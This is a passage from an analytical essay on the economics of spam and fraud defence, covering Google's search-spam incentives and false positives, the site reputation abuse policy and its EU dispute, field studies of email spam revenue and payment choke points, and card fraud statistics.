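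The law did not require the Commission to show harm, so the fine does not establish whether searchers were worse off. Many people may prefer Google's hotel box to a link to another comparison site. The Commission also acknowledged that changes Google had begun testing were substantial progress, and it left open how the decision's principles apply to Google's AI-generated answers.

The decision also does not show that Google neglects spam. Google could put its own hotel box first and still remove every fake hotel site below it. It might have an extra reason to remove them, since those sites compete with the box for customers. Even an engine with no services of its own could let spam build up to save money on engineers.

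The decision supports part of Brin and Page's warning, because the Commission found that Google gave its own services an advantage in what searchers see. But Brin and Page had worried about small, hidden adjustments to scores, whereas the Commission could see these advantages on the results page.

### Reasons to keep spam out

Google often has a direct financial reason to remove spam. If a searcher clicks on a fake review and then buys a vacuum cleaner from Amazon, the review site earns a commission. Google earns nothing from that visit and may have lost a click on one of its shopping ads. The incentive is weaker if the spam page carries ads supplied by Google, because Google keeps part of the ad revenue. Bad results may also push searchers toward the ads on Google's own page. The net effect is not publicly known.

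The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had built brand loyalty by offering a good product and knew users would look elsewhere if it didn't meet their needs. But the court also counted the brand as a barrier to competitors, because people tend to stay with a name they know. Google's reputation may therefore give it a stronger reason to fix an embarrassing result that reaches the newspapers than to prevent a slow decline in quality that few people notice.

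Google has fixed at least one problem because it compared itself with a rival. In 2017 it found that, for certain popular queries, Bing returned its first result sooner 98 percent of the time. Google started a program called Project Folly to reduce the delay, and the court judged the program a success. Delay is easier to correct than spam in one respect, because engineers can time both search engines to see which is slower.

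AI products have added to the competition. Google launched its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, in direct response to Microsoft's chatbot for Bing. The court called this a clear example of Google reacting to a competitor. In 2024, however, it doubted that AI would fundamentally change search soon. The 2020 study predates ChatGPT, so it may understate how much revenue Google would lose if its results got worse today.

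### Freedom to spend less and actual spending

The court did not find that Google had used its freedom to neglect search. The government and the states argued that weak competition had reduced Google's incentive to innovate. They pointed out that Google spent seven times as much on default placements as on research and development. They also cited signs that its search expenses had fallen, a period when its index stopped growing and then shrank, and employee complaints.

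The judge found little evidence that Google had held back new technology or invested less than others in the industry. He wrote that the company "has not sat still" and that search had changed dramatically over 15 years, largely because of Google. He noted that even a monopolist has a reason to innovate, because better products can extend its lead.

This finding is reasonable evidence that Google kept trying. It is weaker evidence that Google did enough, because the plaintiffs had to prove that the default agreements had discouraged innovation, and they failed. The finding also covers innovation in general, including products such as maps and voice search. Google's frequent spam updates show that it kept working on spam, but not whether it did as much as searchers would have wanted.

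The 2020 study gives a rough idea of where Google's interests and searchers' interests could diverge. Suppose that improving quality by one point would gain Google as much as losing a point would cost it, about $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion a year. A repair that removed one kind of spam and raised the score by a hundredth of a point would then be worth $10 million to $14 million a year to Google. If the repair cost $20 million a year, Google would lose money on it. But if 300 million searchers each valued the cleaner results at 50 cents a year, the repair would be worth $150 million a year to them.

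A company that considered only this revenue would leave the spam in place, even if its engineers knew how to remove it. Concern for its reputation or fear of AI rivals might lead it to remove the spam anyway. Even if engineers can repair a proxy as fast as others exploit it, the company paying for the repairs can stop when they no longer benefit it. The first premise of the reassuring argument about AI, that a proxy fails only if optimization outruns correction, leaves out this kind of failure.

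## Case reports of legitimate sites harmed by anti-spam measures

Spam hurts searchers, but a change strong enough to push down most spam sites will usually push down some legitimate ones as well. With these false positives, site owners lose visitors and income, and searchers lose pages that would have helped them.

### Why a detector flags innocent sites

Suppose that 2 percent of a million sites are spam. A detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It demotes 19,000 spam sites and 9,800 legitimate ones, so about a third of the demoted sites are legitimate. The share is this high because legitimate sites outnumber spam sites 49 to 1, so even a small error rate affects many of them.

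The table shows what happens if one thing changes at a time.

| Case | Spam sites demoted | Legitimate sites demoted | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| More cautious detector (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 16,000 | 1,960 | 11% |
| Spam falls to 0.5% of sites | 4,750 | 9,950 | 68% |
| A reviewer who is right 90% of the time checks every flagged site | 17,100 | 980 | 5% |

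The cautious detector spares most innocent sites but misses 4,000 spam sites instead of 1,000. In the third row, spammers have mostly given up, and two thirds of the sites the same detector demotes are innocent. Human review helps a lot if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's. A reviewer who distrusts the same things, such as affiliate links on an unfamiliar site, will often confirm the detector's errors.

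As long as some legitimate sites look like spam on everything Google measures, Google can avoid false positives only by letting through spam that looks the same. But a fall in traffic doesn't prove that Google made a mistake, because only about ten pages fit at the top and a good site also loses its place when a better one overtakes it.

### Sites that lost their readers in 2023

After Panda, Google's 2011 change against content farms, owners who improved their sites might have to wait for the next batch of data. The waits after the helpful content update of September 2023 were much longer. PPC Land (2025) describes several sites that lost traffic. Test Coches, a Spanish car site whose articles were all written by people, lost 3 million monthly readers. An Australian lifestyle publication fell from 8 million monthly visitors to 300,000 and spent $200,000 trying to recover. GGRecon, a British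 gaming publisher, revised its content to fit Google's guidelines, saw no improvement and closed.

The first documented recoveries came with the core update of August 2024, eleven months later. Some of the recovered sites lost visibility again that December. Niche Site Growth, a newsletter for site owners, found a blog of buying guides that stayed more than 90 percent down for over a year, then reached new highs with the core update of June 2025.

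In October 2024 Google invited about 20 site owners to its headquarters. According to attendees, Google admitted that there was "nothing wrong" with the content of many affected publishers. Its engineers went through individual queries but couldn't explain why certain good sites had dropped. Pandu Nayak told the owners he was "very very sorry" and could not promise that their sites would recover.

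If the attendees' reports are accurate, the engineers' apparent failure to trace the faults matters more than the apology, because Google's hand-built signals are supposed to make such faults easy to trace. This system may have been harder to inspect, or too many signals may have interacted.

Moz, a company that sells SEO tools, offered a possible explanation based on its score for how well known a site's brand is. The sites that lost traffic averaged 37, compared with 50 to 52 for the others. Little-known sites may be worse on average, but if Google's measure of quality partly rewarded fame, it would have wrongly demoted good sites that few people had heard of.

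These reports show that Google demoted some good sites, but not how often. Owners who feel wronged complain, and so do spammers who hope to get their traffic back. If 5 percent of innocent owners complain in public and 2 percent of spammers falsely claim to be innocent, the original detector in the table would produce 870 complaints, 490 of them genuine. If engineers cut its false positives by nine tenths, it would still produce 429 complaints, 49 of them genuine. Complaints would fall by only about half, so their number is a poor guide to the number of errors.

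Collections of cases have the same problem. TourScanner's *The Irony of "Helpful"* collects accounts from independent owners, many of whom lost 90 percent or more of their traffic, and owners with smaller losses had less reason to come forward. Niche Site Growth found the blog it describes by searching a traffic database for sites that had dropped and recovered, so we can't tell from this case how many never recovered. To estimate the error rate, Google could draw a random sample of demoted sites, mix them with others, and have raters judge them all without knowing which had been demoted.

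### Renting a newspaper's reputation

Google also penalizes parts of otherwise legitimate sites. Google's *Annex 1* (2026), a submission to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains the exploit that these penalties target. Google uses a site's overall reputation as a ranking signal for every page on it, assuming that a good site's new pages will be good too. A coupon company can exploit this by paying a newspaper to host its pages.

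In a simplified example, a page's score is its own merit plus the reputation of its site.

| Page | Merit | Site reputation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coupon site | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Coupon company, on its own site | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| The same company's page, on a newspaper's site | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The rented page ranks above a better one. It can also appear alongside the company's own copy, showing searchers the same coupons twice. Google compares the practice to buying links. It quotes a co-founder of The Savings Group, which supplied coupon pages to publishers, as saying that such pages "quickly start to rank highly" because publishers' sites have so much authority. Google received more than 1,000 user complaints before it acted.

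In March 2024 Google announced a policy against what it calls site reputation abuse, and began enforcing it through manual actions on 6 May, according to PPC Land (2026). At first a publisher could defend a hosted section by showing that its own editors supervised it. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) removed that defense on 19 November because Google had concluded that "no amount of first-party involvement" changed the nature of the content.

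Google's enforcement of its site reputation abuse policy reached continental Europe in January 2025. Hello Partner (2025), a trade publication for affiliate marketers, reported that newspapers' coupon pages were disappearing from search results, seemingly overnight. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reported that news sites in Germany had dropped out of the top results for a Zalando discount code.

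Whether these pages were false positives depends on whether they are judged by Google's policy or by their usefulness to searchers. Google told the CMA that the policy is not a judgment about the quality of the hosted content. A working discount code is just as useful to a shopper on a newspaper's site as anywhere else. Demoting that page can therefore comply with the policy and still leave the searcher worse off, if no equally good page takes its place.

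### Two accounts of HouseFresh

Google's main example of a site that gained from the policy is HouseFresh, an independent reviewer of air purifiers. It buys and tests the products itself and earns commissions from affiliate links, as Owen (2024) described for Harvard's Nieman Lab.

Google told the CMA that HouseFresh lost traffic in late 2023 because sites engaged in reputation abuse consistently outranked it, and that HouseFresh recovered when Google began enforcing its policy against such abuse. If so, HouseFresh was harmed by spam that Google had not yet removed, rather than by a false positive.

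HouseFresh's own account puts more of the blame on Google. HouseFresh (2024) reported that its visitors from Google fell from 4,000 a day in October 2023 to 200 a day in May 2024, and attributed a 91 percent loss to the March 2024 core update. If both figures count the same visitors, the site was still getting about 2,200 a day before that update. Its article had ranked second for "best budget air purifiers" but now ranked below big publishers' lists and 64 of Google's shopping listings.

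The managing editor, Gisele Navarro, partly agrees with Google about the recovery. In October 2025, when the site's visibility had passed its earlier peak, she said the policy had "levelled the playing field" for product reviews. She also credited Google's ranking updates, a popular YouTube channel and "a lot of luck".

The timing supports a mixed explanation. In The Unscripted SEO Interview Podcast's *Gisele Navarro on Rebuilding HouseFresh After Google* (2026), Navarro dated the first signs of recovery to August 2024 and a further improvement to March 2025. Manual enforcement had begun in May 2024, but Google also released a core update in August. She recalled that, before August, people who searched for HouseFresh by name might find a Reddit post about it instead of the site. Competition from rented review sections can't easily explain that, which suggests that Google had also marked down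 HouseFresh itself.

Google's submission doesn't discuss the helpful content update (HCU), although the LinkedIn post it cites as evidence of the recovery has "post-HCU decimation" in its title. Both sides had something to gain from their version, since Google was defending its policy to a regulator and HouseFresh depended on search traffic for its income.

Navarro said searchers were harmed too. Readers wrote to her that during a wildfire, when HouseFresh wasn't ranking, they had bought air purifiers that did nothing for them. The site's recovery has brought fewer visits than it once would have. Navarro said that clicks had kept falling since Google introduced its AI-written summaries, although the site's positions held.

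HouseFresh had also criticized the policy as too narrow. It covered only content from third parties, so a publisher's own staff could still use the site's reputation to sell unrelated products. HouseFresh's example was Forbes, which had published thousands of articles about pets to support a section selling pet insurance. That section drew an estimated 1.1 million visitors a month.

### The publishers' complaint

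Publishers argued that Google was treating ordinary business as spam. The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026) reports that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are normal sources of income for news organizations, and that a manual action could remove one from search almost overnight. It also reports that the European Publishers Council took the complaint to the European Commission.

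On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act into whether Google was giving publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to search. SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025) notes that the Commission regarded hosting commercial partners' content as a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. A breach could have cost Google up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

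Google called the investigation misguided. A German court had already dismissed a similar challenge and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google drops parasite SEO penalties in Europe under Commission mandate*. The content strategist Lars Lofgren objected on other grounds, arguing that the Commission was protecting large publishers' income from spam while ignoring the thousands of independent sites that Google's ranking changes had wiped out.

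While considering a rule on fair ranking, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority noted that some publishers had lost significant traffic and revenue because of the policy. Google replied in February 2026 that this was the natural result of ending a paid ranking boost. It said publishers could still host partners' pages and promote them to their own readers, and that the penalty did not affect their journalism.

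The CMA had also observed that standalone coupon sites were unaffected, which Google presented as further proof that the policy was fair. This is weak evidence because the rule applies only to hosted pages, so standalone sites would have been unaffected even if Google's reviewers had misjudged every newspaper.

Google offered the Commission concessions in May 2026. Its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), published on 28 August, announced that from 30 August these manual actions would no longer affect results for searchers in the European Economic Area (EEA). Google also lifted earlier actions for those searchers. It may instead separate the hosted section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits.

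In the coupon example, separation would lower the rented page's score from 13 to 7, its score on the company's own site. A manual action could push it well below 7. Publishers may therefore have gained less than it seemed, because a section that depended on the newspaper's reputation can still lose the benefit of that reputation. In 2024, Google had described separation as measuring a section independently, not demoting it.

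Google also rewrote the policy on 28 August. According to *The Same Penalized Page Ranks in Paris and Vanishes in New York* (2026), an analysis on an SEO company's blog, Google replaced a list of examples with factors for its reviewers to weigh, including whether the host site produced a substantial part of the content. A newspaper that closely supervised its coupon partner and never changed its pages could therefore have complied with the policy in summer 2024, violated it that November, and possibly complied again in August 2026.

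Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reported that the Commission welcomed "the repeal of this policy, which unfairly penalised publishers". But Google had not repealed the policy, and the Commission had not formally found it unfair. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) quoted Google as saying that European users were "no less frustrated" than others by the practice the policy targets.

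### European results after 30 August

*Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance*, a commentary from the American think tank ITIF, predicted that the change could make European results less useful and more open to spam. Google complained in September about a record drop in the quality of European search, but that complaint seems to have concerned other changes required by the Digital Markets Act.

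The split is a useful natural experiment because the same page can now be penalized in London but not in Paris. The SEO company suggests that site owners compare a penalized section's clicks from inside and outside the EEA, before and after 30 August. It found no published measurements in the first days, and none seem to have appeared since.

Suppose a coupon section received 100 clicks a day from Germany and 100 from Britain in August, then 300 and 120 in October. Judging by Britain, 20 of the extra German clicks would have come anyway, so lifting the penalty gained the publisher about 180 a day. Google's worldwide spam update of 18 to 21 August should affect both countries and mostly cancel out in the comparison, but the other European changes in September would not.

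Even a clean result would show only what publishers had gained. To find out whether searchers were better off, raters would have to compare results for the same queries from both places without knowing which place each set came from.

### Appeals, notice and narrower penalties

Google notifies site owners of manual actions, and they can ask for reconsideration. According to Google's help pages, fixing only some of the affected pages "will not earn you a partial return". Google has now promised owners of websites in the EEA quick replies with fuller reasons, and some owners can take a dispute to mediation. When it announced this, Google did not say which sites were eligible for mediation or whether it would have to accept the outcome.

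Appeals work best when a person has made a decision that another person can reverse, but even a successful appeal doesn't return the income a site lost while its owner waited. The owners of HouseFresh and GGRecon had no such decision to contest, because a ranking update had changed the scores of all sites at once.

Appeals also let some spam back in. If all 28,800 owners demoted by the original detector appealed, a reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time would restore 8,820 innocent sites and 1,900 spam sites. If every rejected spammer could try twice more, with the same independent chance each time, about 5,100 spam sites would return in total. Limiting repeat appeals would keep most of those sites out, but it would leave some honest owners without another chance.

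Grace periods help owners who can tell that a new rule applies to them. Google gave sites two months before it enforced the March 2024 policy, and Forbes reportedly blocked its coupon pages from Google's index before the deadline. But when Google tightened the policy's wording in November 2024, the change took effect the same day. A grace period would have done little for HouseFresh, whose editor spent months trying to work out what was wrong with the site. Grace periods also let spammers keep earning money until the deadline.

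Narrow penalties limit the harm from each mistake. If a coupon section brings in 5 percent of a newspaper's visitors, wrongly penalizing it puts only those visitors at risk, whereas HouseFresh lost 95 percent of its visitors from Google. The penalty can still be severe for the section. HouseFresh's *Beware of the Google AI salesman and its cronies* describes entire sections of major websites disappearing from the index for at least a few months, although Google told the CMA that it removes no content outright.

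Separation is milder, because a useful section wrongly classified as independent can still rank on its own merits if Google recognizes them without help from the newspaper's name. A good section with no reputation of its own would face the same difficulty as the small independent sites that lost their readers in 2023.

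## Field studies of email spam: what it costs to attack

Appeals and narrow penalties limit the harm that anti-spam rules do to honest site owners. It is harder to know what the rules cost spammers, because web spammers rarely disclose their finances. Researchers know more about email spammers' income, partly because one team took control of part of a spam network and watched its campaigns from the inside.

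An email provider doesn't have to block every spam message. If spam stops paying, most spammers will stop sending it. A campaign makes money if

messages sent × share delivered × response rate × profit per sale > cost of the campaign

The response rate is the share of delivered messages that lead to a sale. Filters reduce the share delivered, but defenders can also change the other terms, for example by making it harder for the seller to collect payment.

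### Inside a spam network

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied Storm, a network of hacked computers whose operators sent it instructions through intermediary machines. The researchers ran eight of these machines and changed the links in the instructions that passed through, so that people who clicked on the spam arrived at harmless copies of the advertised sites. The copy of an online pharmacy recorded who tried to buy but never collected card numbers.

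The table follows the pharmacy campaign over 26 days.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million |
| Messages that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

Storm therefore sent about 12.4 million messages for each attempted purchase. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. The pharmacy and the spammer probably split such revenue about equally, which would leave the spammer about $3.93 per million.

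Hiring someone to deliver spam cost a little under $80 per million messages, about 20 times what this campaign earned. Because Storm's operators kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, Kanich and colleagues inferred that they were probably running the campaign themselves, at roughly the cost of two or three good programmers.

With only 28 orders, chance alone could easily have made the count 19 or 40. Even 40 orders would have earned the spammer only $5.61 per million messages, so a spammer who hired someone to deliver them would still have lost money. Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers not to assume the same response rate for other campaigns.

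### What halving delivery does

If better filters had halved the share of messages delivered, the same campaign would have produced about 14 orders, and the break-even cost of sending a million messages would have fallen from $3.93 to $1.96. A spammer who paid $3 per million would have gone from a profit to a loss.

Storm's operators, by contrast, had mostly fixed costs. The researchers, who handled only about 1.5 percent of the network, estimated that all of it could bring in $3.5 million a year, or $1.75 million after the split. Halving delivery would have cut that to $875,000. If three programmers cost $450,000 a year, the operators would still have made a profit of $425,000. Delivery would have had to fall by about three quarters before they lost money.

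Spammers could also have responded to filters by sending more messages. An extra million messages costs the owner of a network almost nothing, so the owner has a reason to send more as long as a filter leaves any profit per message. Kanich and colleagues wrote that filters had forced spammers to send more.

The large email providers were already blocking almost all spam. The researchers had Storm send pharmacy spam to their own test accounts, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these messages reached a Gmail or Yahoo inbox. None reached a Hotmail inbox. But many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective protection, and together they had many users. Because each message costs almost nothing to send, a spammer can accept the failures at Gmail and rely on sales to people who use other mail systems.

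### From word filters to sender reputation

Early filters looked for particular words, so spammers misspelled them. Bayesian filters, which became popular in the early 2000s, learned from examples how much more common each word was in spam than in legitimate mail. Spammers responded by padding their messages with words common in legitimate mail, as the spammer does in Dalvi and colleagues' model.

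Storm's software wrote a different version of the message for every address so that filters couldn't recognize copies. Designers could retrain their filters on the new messages, but spammers could change the text again at almost no cost.

Providers therefore also judged the sender. Shared blacklists record the network addresses of computers that have sent spam, and many mail servers refuse messages from those addresses. Of the 40,864 computers that reported to Storm on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on one such list. Most were on it before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and the rest of those listed were typically added within an hour and a half.

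Blacklisting reduced delivery at most of the domains that Storm targeted, but blocked computers were cheap to replace. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, cites 2009 prices for access to hacked computers of about $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia. A new sender therefore cost between half a cent and 20 cents.

Blacklists also do little to stop forged senders, because email originally let anyone write any address in the "From" line. To authenticate its mail, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send it, or a key for checking a signature on each message. The owner can also publish a DMARC record, which specifies what other mail systems should do with messages that fail these checks.

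Authentication shows which domain a message came from, but not whether the domain's owner is honest. A spammer can register a domain for under a dollar and authenticate every message sent from it. Still, authentication lets providers attach a reputation to each domain, and it makes it harder for spammers to exploit a bank's reputation by pretending to send from its domain.

### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

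Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Google phased in the rules, starting with temporary failures so that senders could fix their systems before it rejected their mail. It set June 2024 as the earliest date for enforcing the DMARC requirement, and in November 2025 it tightened enforcement with both temporary and permanent rejections.

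The DMARC requirement is weak by itself, because senders can comply with a record in which they ask other mail systems to take no action against forged messages. But they still have to set up the record, which is a step toward a stricter one.

Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 75 percent under a requirement that was earlier and simpler than the 2024 rules. This figure measures compliance rather than spam, because a spammer who started authenticating messages would have contributed to the fall. There is little public evidence of how the 2024 rules have affected spam.

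In 2023 Google said its defenses stopped more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2023). Up to about 15 million a day could still have reached inboxes. The block rate is a poor measure of progress. If spammers sent twice as much crude spam and Google caught all the extra messages, the rate would rise from 99.9 to 99.95 percent, but users would see as much spam as before.

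### Legitimate mail that goes missing

A block rate also leaves out the legitimate mail that a filter hides. Suppose a filter wrongly moves one legitimate message in a thousand to the spam folder. Someone who receives 20 legitimate messages a day would lose about seven a year, and one of them might be a job offer. These errors are hard to count because the sender usually assumes the message arrived and the recipient doesn't know to look for it. A rejected message is easier to notice because the sender normally gets an error message.

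The bulk sender rules put some of the burden on honest organizations. Google won't help a sender with delivery problems while users report more than 0.3 percent of its messages as spam. For a charity that sends a newsletter to 5,000 people, that limit is 15 complaints. Some readers press the spam button because it is easier than finding out how to unsubscribe, so the one-click unsubscribe link that Google requires can protect honest senders too.

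### What language models change

The field studies of spammers' income predate the widespread use of language models, so they can't show how much AI-written spam earns. The break-even condition suggests where AI would matter most. Storm's software already produced many variations of a message for almost nothing, so cheaper writing would hardly have changed its costs.

Suppose a language model can look up each recipient and write a personal message for a tenth of a cent. A million messages would cost $1,000, about 250 times what Storm's pharmacy spam earned its senders per million messages. At a profit of $49 per order, the campaign would need one order per 49,000 messages to break even, whereas Storm got one per 12.4 million.

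Phishing, in which the sender poses as someone the recipient trusts to steal money or passwords, can bring in far more per success than selling pills. If each success were worth $5,000, one in 5 million messages would cover the cost. Personalized AI messages are therefore likely to become profitable for phishing long before they do for pill sales. They could also be harder to filter, because each one may resemble ordinary business mail and the sender doesn't need to send many.

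### Following a purchase to the bank

In 2011, Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, grouped the sites by the organizations that ran them, and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software.

One order shows how many businesses a sale involved. A hacked computer sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a domain registered through a Russian company. The domain's address records were on a machine in China, and the shop's website was on a machine in Brazil. A site in Turkey took the card details, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money. The pills arrived from India ten days later.

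A defender could try to interrupt the sale at any of these points, but the costs of replacing them differ enormously.

| Resource | Supply | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 in bulk |
| Web server | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers | From about $30 a month, or less for hacked computers |
| Bank account for card payments | Few banks willing to take such customers | Set-up fees and days or weeks of delay |

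The researchers obtained payment details for 76 orders, which went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. This percentage is weighted by the amount of spam that advertised each seller, not by the money each bank received. It also assumes that each seller used the same bank for all its sites, which was true of nearly all the test orders.

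The scarcity persisted when the researchers kept buying for another four months. Many sellers changed banks, but they almost always moved to one the researchers had already identified, and only one new bank appeared.

### Cutting off merchant accounts

Companies whose products the spammers were copying soon exploited this weakness. An investigator buys something from a spam-advertised shop to identify the bank that receives the payment. The brand's owner then complains to Visa or MasterCard, which warns the bank. The bank faces escalating fines unless it disputes the complaint or stops the sales (Krebs on Security, 2012).

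A seller who loses an account can also lose money already earned, because banks often hold back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller with card sales of $2 million a month could have $1.2 million held back at once. The test purchase costs the investigator a few tens of dollars.

For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tried to place 676 orders with 40 groups of drug and software sellers over two years, and 429 succeeded. Sellers' accounts named in a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. The table compares these accounts with ones that sellers stopped using without a known complaint, and shows where the researchers' next payment to the same seller went.

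| Next payment | No known complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, which is expensive for the sellers. But most found another bank, and the share who seemed to stop taking cards was hardly higher than among sellers with no complaint against them.

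The results were better for pirated software than for drugs. No later order succeeded for 6 of the 16 software accounts named in complaints, compared with 4 of the 32 drug accounts. A large software company, which Savage (2013) identifies as Microsoft, had complained about every seller it could find and then about each new account they opened. Savage dates the start of these complaints to November 2011. Within days, sellers were announcing that their banks had frozen their accounts. One participant in a Russian-language forum later wrote that all the software programs had closed.

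Some of this disruption occurred because a Latvian bank that several software sellers used collapsed in an unrelated banking crisis at about the same time. Still, the sellers' messages and their failure to find lasting replacements suggest that the complaints caused most of the disruption.

### How the sellers responded

The sellers then began screening customers to keep out investigators. Some telephoned new customers before charging them, and others demanded a copy of a driver's license or a prescription. McCoy (2016) describes payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

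These filters also had false positives. After one drug program began to require photo identification, one of its spammers complained that only about 10 percent of orders still went through. If that was typical, income per message fell by about 90 percent without any improvement in email filters.

Other responses cost the sellers less. Two programs that sold software dropped the complaining company's products and kept their bank accounts, because only a brand's owner could file a complaint about that brand. Drug sellers began to offer generic versions, and many disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. Mislabeled card payments rose from roughly 10 percent of the researchers' drug purchases in 2010 to almost 70 percent in the last two months of the study. Mislabeling carries high fines, so it made the sellers' accounts more fragile.

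Sellers could also give up cards, but they may lose customers. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) analyzed the leaked customer records of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, the service switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to do the same. Cryptocurrency is more familiar now, so such a switch might lose fewer customers.

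### Why a scarce resource is a better target than text

Levchenko and colleagues measure the damage from an intervention as the cost of replacing what the spammer lost, plus the sales missed in the meantime. Suppose a seller makes a profit of $10,000 a day. If a new filter blocks the seller's messages and rewording them takes an hour, the interruption costs about $400. If the seller loses a bank account and needs three weeks to open another, it costs $210,000, plus any money the bank has held back.

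Email providers also have to judge billions of messages by their wording, and any stricter rule will filter out some legitimate ones. An investigator who has bought counterfeit pills knows which account received the money, and closing that account doesn't filter out any legitimate mail.

The method works only against spammers who need card payments, so it does nothing about messages that spread malicious software or promote a stock the spammer already owns. It also gives banks and card companies a power they could use against unpopular but lawful businesses. The pressure has to continue, because the sellers who survived the first complaints learned to avoid the next ones.

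### What spam costs everyone else

Rao and Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore cost society about $100 for every dollar of revenue. The true ratio was probably higher, since the cost estimate covers only the United States.

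Spam could therefore do serious harm even while filters kept most of it out of people's inboxes, because companies still had to pay for the filtering and users had to delete what got through.

The ratio also means that a small increase in spammers' costs could save the public a lot. Rao and Reiley recommended action against payment processing and other choke points to make many campaigns unprofitable at the going rate of $20 to $50 per million messages, according to *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*. At Storm's response rate, a spammer who hired someone at even the lowest of these prices would have lost money, so profitable campaigns must have earned at least five times as much per message as Storm did.

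Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) questioned whether email providers have too little incentive to fight spam. A provider that lets in too much spam will lose users, so it bears part of the harm itself. But it gains little from closing a counterfeiter's bank account, because most of the benefit goes to its competitors' users.

### Why web spam can afford to spend more

An email spammer earns a tiny amount from each of millions of messages, while a web spammer can earn a living from one page. Suppose a fake review ranks first for a popular product and gets 30,000 visits a month. If 2 percent of visitors buy something and each sale pays a $4 commission, the page earns $2,400 a month. Its owner could spend $10,000 on links and an old domain and recover the money in a little over four months.

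The profit depends mainly on how long the page keeps its rank. If the search engine has a 20 percent chance of catching the page each month, the page lasts five months on average and earns $12,000, a profit of $2,000. If the chance rises to 30 percent, the expected income falls to $8,000, a loss of $2,000. The engine can therefore deter this kind of spam without catching every page immediately, as long as it catches pages soon enough that their owners expect to lose money.

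But if language models and cheap domains cut the cost to $1,000, a page that survives for only one month still makes a $1,400 profit. That fits Bevendorff and colleagues' finding that many review sites disappeared within a year. The engine then has to catch such pages within about two weeks or keep them from ranking at all.

Web spam may also have a payment bottleneck. Fake review sites depend on commissions from a few large shops, and many content sites on advertising networks. He and Govindan traced 18 mass-produced sites to a single advertising account, so closing that account would have cut off all 18 sites' advertising income. Google runs one of the largest advertising networks, so it could take away a spammer's income as well as the spammer's rank, but it would lose its own share of the revenue.

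## Loss statistics from payment fraud

Payment fraud is the best measured of the three contests. Cardholders who find an unfamiliar charge have a good reason to tell the bank, which will often refund it, so they eventually report most fraudulent payments. Banks can therefore count most of what fraudsters take, and regulators and banking groups publish the totals. By contrast, searchers who land on a bad page seldom tell the search engine, and researchers have to estimate what spammers earn.

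### How a bank scores a payment

When someone pays by card, the bank's software has about a second at most to score how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. It compares the amount, shop, location and device with the customer's earlier payments and with known frauds. The bank approves payments with low scores and declines those with high ones. For payments in between, it may ask for more proof, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

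The scoring model learns from past payments, labelled fraudulent if the customer disputed them and genuine if not. Engineers retrain it as new disputes come in. These disputes provide the separate check on quality that Google gets from human raters, but they arrive late. If half the victims of a new trick take more than a month to notice it, at least half of June's cases will still be labelled genuine when engineers retrain the model on 1 July.

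Some customers also dispute purchases they really made. In a survey described in PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), false claims accounted for 4.5 percent of the money lost to fraud, about double their share a year earlier. Declined payments are another gap in the data. Nobody disputes a payment that never went through, so the bank may not find out that it was genuine unless the customer calls.

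### Fraud as a share of spending

The European Central Bank (ECB) has the longest consistent series on card fraud, using figures from card networks that cover almost the entire market, according to its *Seventh report on card fraud*. The fraud rate was highest in 2008, the first year of the series, at 0.048 percent of card spending, the ECB reported. By 2021 it had fallen to 0.028 percent, according to the ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021*.

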